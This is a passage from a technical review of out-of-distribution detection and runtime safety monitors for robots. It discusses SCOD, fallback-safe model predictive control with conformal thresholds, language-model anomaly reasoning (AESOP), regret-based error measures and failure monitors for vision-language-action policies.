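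*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines *out of model scope* slightly differently. An input is out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its estimate normally relies. A monitor can check for these features during flight, when it can't check whether the estimate is correct because nobody knows the right answer.

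### Can uncertainty reveal where an input came from?

Li and colleagues agree with Pavone's group that current detectors measure the wrong thing, but disagree about what they should measure. They think a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Detectors built on classifiers instead measure whether the input produces unusual features or an uncertain label.

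A classifier can have good reason to be unsure about a familiar image, such as a photograph of several objects, because more than one label is right. When Li and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to separate such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Detectors based on the classifier's outputs also missed many OOD images, accepting more than 60% of them on average when thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images.

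A better formula can't fully solve this, because the network lacks some of the necessary information. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector has in advance. The classifier still could not completely separate the two. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult benchmark was more than 0.05 below the perfect score of 1.

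Some poor results are simply due to errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal.

The criticism also applies to SCOD, which gives an unfamiliar object a low score if every plausible weight setting gives it the same confident label. SCOD's defenders have three replies.

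They can give up the claim that SCOD detects where an input came from. Sharma and colleagues set out to find inputs far from the training data "and thus likely" to produce wrong predictions, but Guérin and colleagues show that distance from the training data is an unreliable sign of error. SCOD's formula still measures whether the training data determine a prediction, which is closer to what a robot needs to know. The error-based TaxiNet test offers some support for this reading.

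The second reply is that epistemic uncertainty can remain as data accumulate, because a large network has too many weights for the data to determine them all. Each training example constrains at most as many directions in weight space as the network has outputs. TaxiNet has two outputs, so 50,000 images constrain at most 100,000 of its more than 11 million directions. The single layer that Li and colleagues tested, by contrast, has few enough weights for a modest dataset to determine them all. Still, a large network's output on a given unfamiliar input may not depend on the undetermined directions.

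The third reply is that epistemic uncertainty often works in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of it on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information, which compares an ensemble's total uncertainty with that of its members, separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, although the result can depend on the kind of shift. For deciding which predictions to withhold, however, the best measure was the one that matched how the task penalizes errors. This fits the system-level view, because the right measure of uncertainty then depends on the consequences of an error. Some researchers who use such scores have become more careful about them. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) includes an OOD test but expressly does not claim that the scores are reliable detectors in general.

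Li and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues have different aims, but they agree that when conditions change only mildly, as with noisy images or a new hospital's scanner, it is often better for a model to keep working than to flag the data as unfamiliar. Improving detection can make that harder. Li and colleagues found that training a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a chosen set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

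### The difficulty of judging the whole system

A judgment about the whole robot is harder to keep valid than one about a model. A model's scope changes when engineers retrain it, but a robot's competence also changes with its planner, speed and position. If a company raises its drones' cruising speed from 5 to 20 metres per second, some previously harmless misses become dangerous, even though the network and the images are the same. Engineers would have to retest a system-level monitor after each such update, whereas SCOD's scores would not change.

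The monitor must also predict consequences before they occur. Recognizing that a missed object was a tree in the drone's path requires the information that the camera network failed to provide. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bird and the tree complicate their first question, and they suggest using additional sensors. This works if another sensor can detect the tree. But Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so there may be no independent way to check the network's output. Any learned model that predicts the consequences may also receive unfamiliar data.

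A further problem with the household manipulator is that its single network produces actions, not a list of detected objects, so an engineer cannot trace how one missed object affects the plan.

### What safety engineers still want from detectors

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed the field from a safety engineering perspective. They cite the 2022 position paper and share its main complaint that most research examines how OOD data affect one component, not how the effects spread through the system. They also criticize researchers who treat "in distribution" as safe and "OOD" as unsafe. A robot can handle many unfamiliar situations safely, and a detector that is right 99% of the time can still leave serious hazards.

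Yet their review also gives a reason to keep detectors that look only for unfamiliar conditions. Before deployment, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. This argument holds only for the conditions they specified, called the operational design domain. If a car designed for Europe encounters a Chinese traffic sign, it has left that domain and the safety case no longer covers it, even if nothing bad happens. A monitor that raised an alarm only when it predicted harm could miss that the car had left the domain.

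Hodge and colleagues want measurable requirements for detectors, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a general demand for robustness. For safety-critical uses, they consider missing few OOD inputs more important than a high AUROC. But too many false alarms slow the robot down and make operators distrust it. A detector should therefore ignore changes that don't matter to the task. A ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should not stop because a ceiling is black.

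They also want benchmarks that cover more than images, explanations that help people understand an alarm, and guarantees about computing time. Very few papers report how long their methods take to run, and even fewer consider the worst case. Sharma and colleagues did report SCOD's time per input, but a robot that has to brake within a fixed distance needs an upper limit on that time. Hodge and colleagues also judge that approximate Bayesian methods such as ensembles are insufficient for most safety-critical uses at runtime, though engineers can use them to test models before deployment and in systems with looser safety requirements.

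## What have Pavone's group and others built on these two papers?

One follow-up to SCOD uses it outside the robot's control loop, to choose which images people should label.

### Choosing varied images to label

A satellite that uses a camera and a neural network to estimate another spacecraft's position and orientation will encounter backgrounds and camera faults missing from the network's training images. Its operators can retrain the network on new images, but the satellite has little storage and only brief radio contact, and every label costs money. In *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed DS-SCOD to select a small, varied subset of each batch of images.

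Labelling the images with the highest SCOD scores can waste effort, because they may all be unfamiliar in the same way. DS-SCOD therefore compares the images' Jacobians, scaled by how strongly the outputs affect the predicted distribution. If two images have similar Jacobians, their predictions depend on the same weights, so labelling one provides much of the information that labelling the other would.

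Suppose a model has two weights, which the training data do not constrain, and three new images have scaled Jacobians of (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2). SCOD gives the first two images the highest scores, but labelling both would provide no information about the second weight. DS-SCOD looks for a few images whose scaled Jacobians have a weighted sum close to the batch total of (6, 2). Counting one (3, 0) image twice and the (0, 2) image once gives exactly that total, so DS-SCOD selects one image of each kind.

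The selection formula uses the Jacobians but not SCOD's sketch of the training data, so it measures how much the new images overlap with each other but not with the original training set.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a network on 300 simulated images of a satellite against empty space. They gave it 100 batches of 20 images, some with the Earth in the background or lens flare, and added more and more faulty pixels. After each batch, they retrained the network on the images the algorithm had selected.

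Even selecting images at random helped. Choosing those with the highest SCOD scores worked better on average, and DS-SCOD worked best. Labelling the 1,000 images it selected worked about as well as labelling all 2,000, but 1,000 is still more than three times the size of the original training set. The test also covered only one simulated dataset and supplied correct labels immediately, whereas a real satellite would have to wait for them.

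### Keeping a fallback within reach

Labelling improves the next version of a network but does not protect the robot when the current version fails. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller that always keeps a safe fallback available.

In model predictive control (MPC), software plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC computes two plans each time. One pursues the task using the camera network's estimates, and the other leads to a recovery set, a set of states where the robot can stay safe without the network, such as standing in an empty field. Both plans must begin with the same action so that the robot can still switch to the fallback if an alarm sounds at the next step.

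In one simulation, a drone using Fallback-Safe MPC had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe. It slowed down, kept a landing area on the near side within reach, and crossed once it had found a plan to reach the far side safely. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the vision system failed, the drone crash-landed on the strip. The simulation gave Fallback-Safe MPC a perfect alarm, which no real robot has.

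The 2023 paper sets the threshold for a real alarm using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a score into a decision with a controlled error rate. Engineers first run trials in the new conditions while measuring the robot's true state. In each trial, they record the OOD score at the first moment when the network's error exceeds what the controller can tolerate.

Suppose they have recorded 19 such scores. If the next trip comes from the same conditions, its score at the first fault is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among them. A threshold at the lowest recorded score will therefore miss the fault 1 time in 20. Images from a single trip are correlated, but the method uses only one moment from each trip, so only the trips need to be independent.

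This reasoning works for any OOD score, even a useless one, but a poor score leads to a low threshold and many false alarms.

The main theorem combines the alarm with the controller. If a fallback exists at the start and no alarm has sounded, the robot stays within its safety limits for the whole trip with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| + 1} - \mathrm{TV}$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk the engineers choose and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of recorded faults. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the situations in which faults first occur differ between the trials and real use. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With $\delta = 0.05$, 99 recorded faults and identical distributions, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of at least 94%.

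The theorem assumes that some sensors remain accurate when the camera network fails, that disturbances such as wind stay within known limits, and that engineers have identified a recovery set. It also assumes that the trials represent real use, which is the most demanding assumption. If engineers run their trials in rain and the robot then encounters snow, TV may be large and cannot be bounded tightly without further assumptions. The guarantee therefore covers conditions missing from the network's training data only if the trials included them.

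Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway, a task similar to TaxiNet's. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In a demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

The OOD score in these tests was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, not a score from SCOD. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training images, and it usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which required only a reliable speed measurement. The group used 100 trips in varied weather to set the threshold and 900 more to test it.

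The share of missed faults stayed within the theoretical limit at every risk level. The monitor almost never raised an alarm on trips without a fault, even at a risk level of 5%. At 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Without the fallback, it would have left the runway on more than 80% of the trips on which the monitor stopped it.

The remaining stops were unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues attribute them to the imperfect OOD score, but the false-alarm rate was low, so most of them probably followed a real perception error that exceeded the limit but was too small to take the aircraft off the runway. The monitor is closer to the system-level view because its limit reflects what the controller can tolerate, but the limit still applies to one component's error.

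### Familiar objects in unfamiliar roles

A robot can also fail when its perception is correct. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, call such cases semantic failure modes, because the danger depends on what the scene means for the task. For example, a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights may confuse a self-driving car even though its network correctly recognizes the lights. An air taxi may locate its landing pad precisely without registering that the building below is on fire.

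SCOD is poorly suited to detecting them. If the training data include many traffic lights, the network may recognize the ones on the truck under every plausible setting of its weights, so the uncertainty score stays low. That score is accurate for the network's prediction, but the prediction doesn't establish whether these lights control traffic, which is what matters.

The group's system, AESOP, divides the problem between two language models. A small, fast one converts a text description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares this embedding with stored ones from scenes in which the robot worked well, and flags the scene if even the most similar ones are too different. A larger, slower model then assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, selects a fallback. An unfamiliar object that doesn't affect the task should therefore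 not end the mission.

While the slower model runs, the robot has to keep all its fallbacks available. AESOP extends Fallback-Safe MPC by planning several escape routes that share the same first actions for as long as the model may take to respond. In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. With the 2023 controller, which didn't account for the delay, it did so in 23% of them.

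That simulation assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds. In the group's hardware measurements, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when it wrote out its reasoning first. The simulated drone, at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, would travel about 47 metres in that time. GPT-4 with written reasoning was also the most accurate of the models tested on air-taxi anomalies, judging 90% of them correctly, compared with 52% for the small Llama 2 model. In experiments with a real drone, the group used GPT-3.5, which took about 3 seconds. It correctly let the drone land when a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and sent the drone elsewhere when another drone occupied the landing box.

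The group also compared AESOP's fast detector with SCOD on simulated driving scenes based on documented failures of self-driving cars. Balanced accuracy averages the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Monitor | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | Correct list of objects | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
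| MPNet embeddings | Correct list of objects | 69% | 5% | 0.82 |
| CLIP embeddings | Camera image | 86% | 5% | 0.90 |
| CLIP embeddings, normal data from other routes | Camera image | 99% | 57% | 0.71 |
| SCOD on an object detector | Camera image | 40% | 6% | 0.67 |

The gap between 0.95 and 0.67 exaggerates AESOP's advantage because the text-based detectors received correct object lists, while SCOD used an image network. CLIP, a model that relates images to text, also worked from images and at first clearly beat SCOD. Most of that lead disappeared when the stored normal scenes came only from routes without anomalies, because CLIP then flagged ordinary scenery on the other routes. Embeddings can therefore share a weakness of older OOD scores, which is reacting to visual changes that don't matter to the task.

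### Measuring errors by their consequences

AESOP uses a language model to judge consequences, whereas an earlier system calculates them. Farid, Veer and colleagues, including Pavone, built that system to monitor the software that predicts where other cars will go. Their paper, *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), came out a few months before the position paper.

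Suppose a self-driving car predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. The error is dangerous if the neighbour turns into the self-driving car's lane, but harmless if it turns away by the same amount. The monitor samples many possible movements from the predictor and calculates how dangerous each would be for the self-driving car, for example by how close the two cars would come. It raises an alarm if the actual movement is more dangerous than nearly all the sampled ones.

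The check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because it reuses samples that the planner already needs. It had the highest AUROC of the methods Farid and colleagues compared. However, it reacts only after the cost has risen, and it relies on perception to detect the other car. Their theory can give a strong guarantee against either missed failures or false alarms, but not both.

Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the example of the two turns in *System-Level Anomalies*, slides for a course on the safety of AI in robots. Bajcsy points out that both predictions have the same numerical error, but only one causes the system to fail. Bajcsy then cites the position paper for the idea that system-level errors are a small part of all prediction errors, and asks how to define them formally.

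Bajcsy's answer comes from her own group's paper, *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024). It measures regret, the difference between the best reward the robot could have earned in hindsight and the reward it did earn. A wrong prediction causes no regret if the robot would have done the same thing with a correct one.

Raw rewards are hard to compare across situations. In one simulated scene, a car wrongly expected a stopped truck to move and hit it, with a regret of 11.4. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic, with a regret of 11.7. To put such cases on one scale, Nakamura and colleagues convert rewards into probabilities, so that better actions become more likely:

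$$\mathrm{Regret} = \max_{a} P(a \mid h) - P(\hat{a} \mid h)$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the action the robot took, $a$ ranges over the actions it could have taken, and $h$ is what the other road users actually did. The collision then has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. The formula also works for planners without an explicit reward, as long as they assign probabilities to actions.

Calculating regret requires knowing what happened next, so it can't serve as a warning, but it can identify useful training data. In simulated driving, retraining the predictor on the 23% of data with the highest regret worked about as well as retraining it on all the data. This is one way to decide which data to keep, a problem raised in the position paper. Unlike DS-SCOD, it selects data by their effect on the robot's behaviour.

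The Conference on Robot Learning hosted a workshop on OOD problems in robotics in 2023, and the workshop returned at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2025. Its agenda closely resembles the position paper's, with sessions on detecting unfamiliar situations, managing data over a robot's lifetime and defining domain shift in terms of the task.

These responses show clear interest among specialists in robot safety, but not wide adoption. They develop the paper's argument and do not dispute it. Bajcsy is also not entirely independent of Pavone, since they both worked on *StressDream*, a 2026 paper on testing robots with simulated video.

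### Monitoring robot policies in 2026

Recent robots often run on vision-language-action models, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These robots are close to the hypothetical household manipulator in the position paper. Because the networks have no separate modules to inspect, researchers have looked for signs of failure in the robot's behaviour and the network's internal activity.

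Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which Pavone co-supervised, takes the first approach. A monitor called Sentinel checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent with each other, while a vision-language model checks whether the robot is making progress on its task. Neither check needs examples of failure.

Two other studies from 2026 use OOD scores as baselines, but neither includes SCOD. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect failure from a robot model's internal activity, using recordings labelled only as successes or failures. They tested it on simulated manipulation tasks with OpenVLA, a widely available robot model. The network's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on tasks from its training data and 0.83 on new ones. The best OOD score's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to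 0.64, and scores based on the model's output probabilities did little better than guessing on either set of tasks.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, needed only successful demonstrations. Their method estimates from the model's internal activity how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind schedule. In simulation, its AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones was 0.91 on all tasks together and 0.90 on tasks left out of its training. Two OOD scores based on camera images had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on all tasks together, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on the left-out tasks.

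On new tasks with a real robot arm, the progress monitor averaged 0.81 at distinguishing normal moments from those after a failure, compared with 0.69 for the best OOD score. Each task had only 20 attempts. The alarm can also come late. In simulation, with false alarms held to 5%, the monitor caught only 19% of failures by the halfway point of the attempt and 64% by the end.

The drop on new tasks is expected under the system-level view. Everything about a new task may look unfamiliar, including the attempts that succeed, so unfamiliarity becomes a poor sign of failure. The studies found weaker results for Sentinel's consistency check, which had an AUROC of 0.48 in the simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues. They tested it without the vision-language model that normally accompanies it.

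Pavone's work at NVIDIA also includes Alpamayo, a family of driving models that generate written reasoning about a scene along with a planned path. The reasoning is meant to help the car handle unusual events by identifying what matters in them, which would enlarge the model's domain of competence. A monitor only detects when the car has left that domain. The two approaches can be combined, and a car using Alpamayo in unfamiliar scenes would still need a check on whether the model's reasoning is right.
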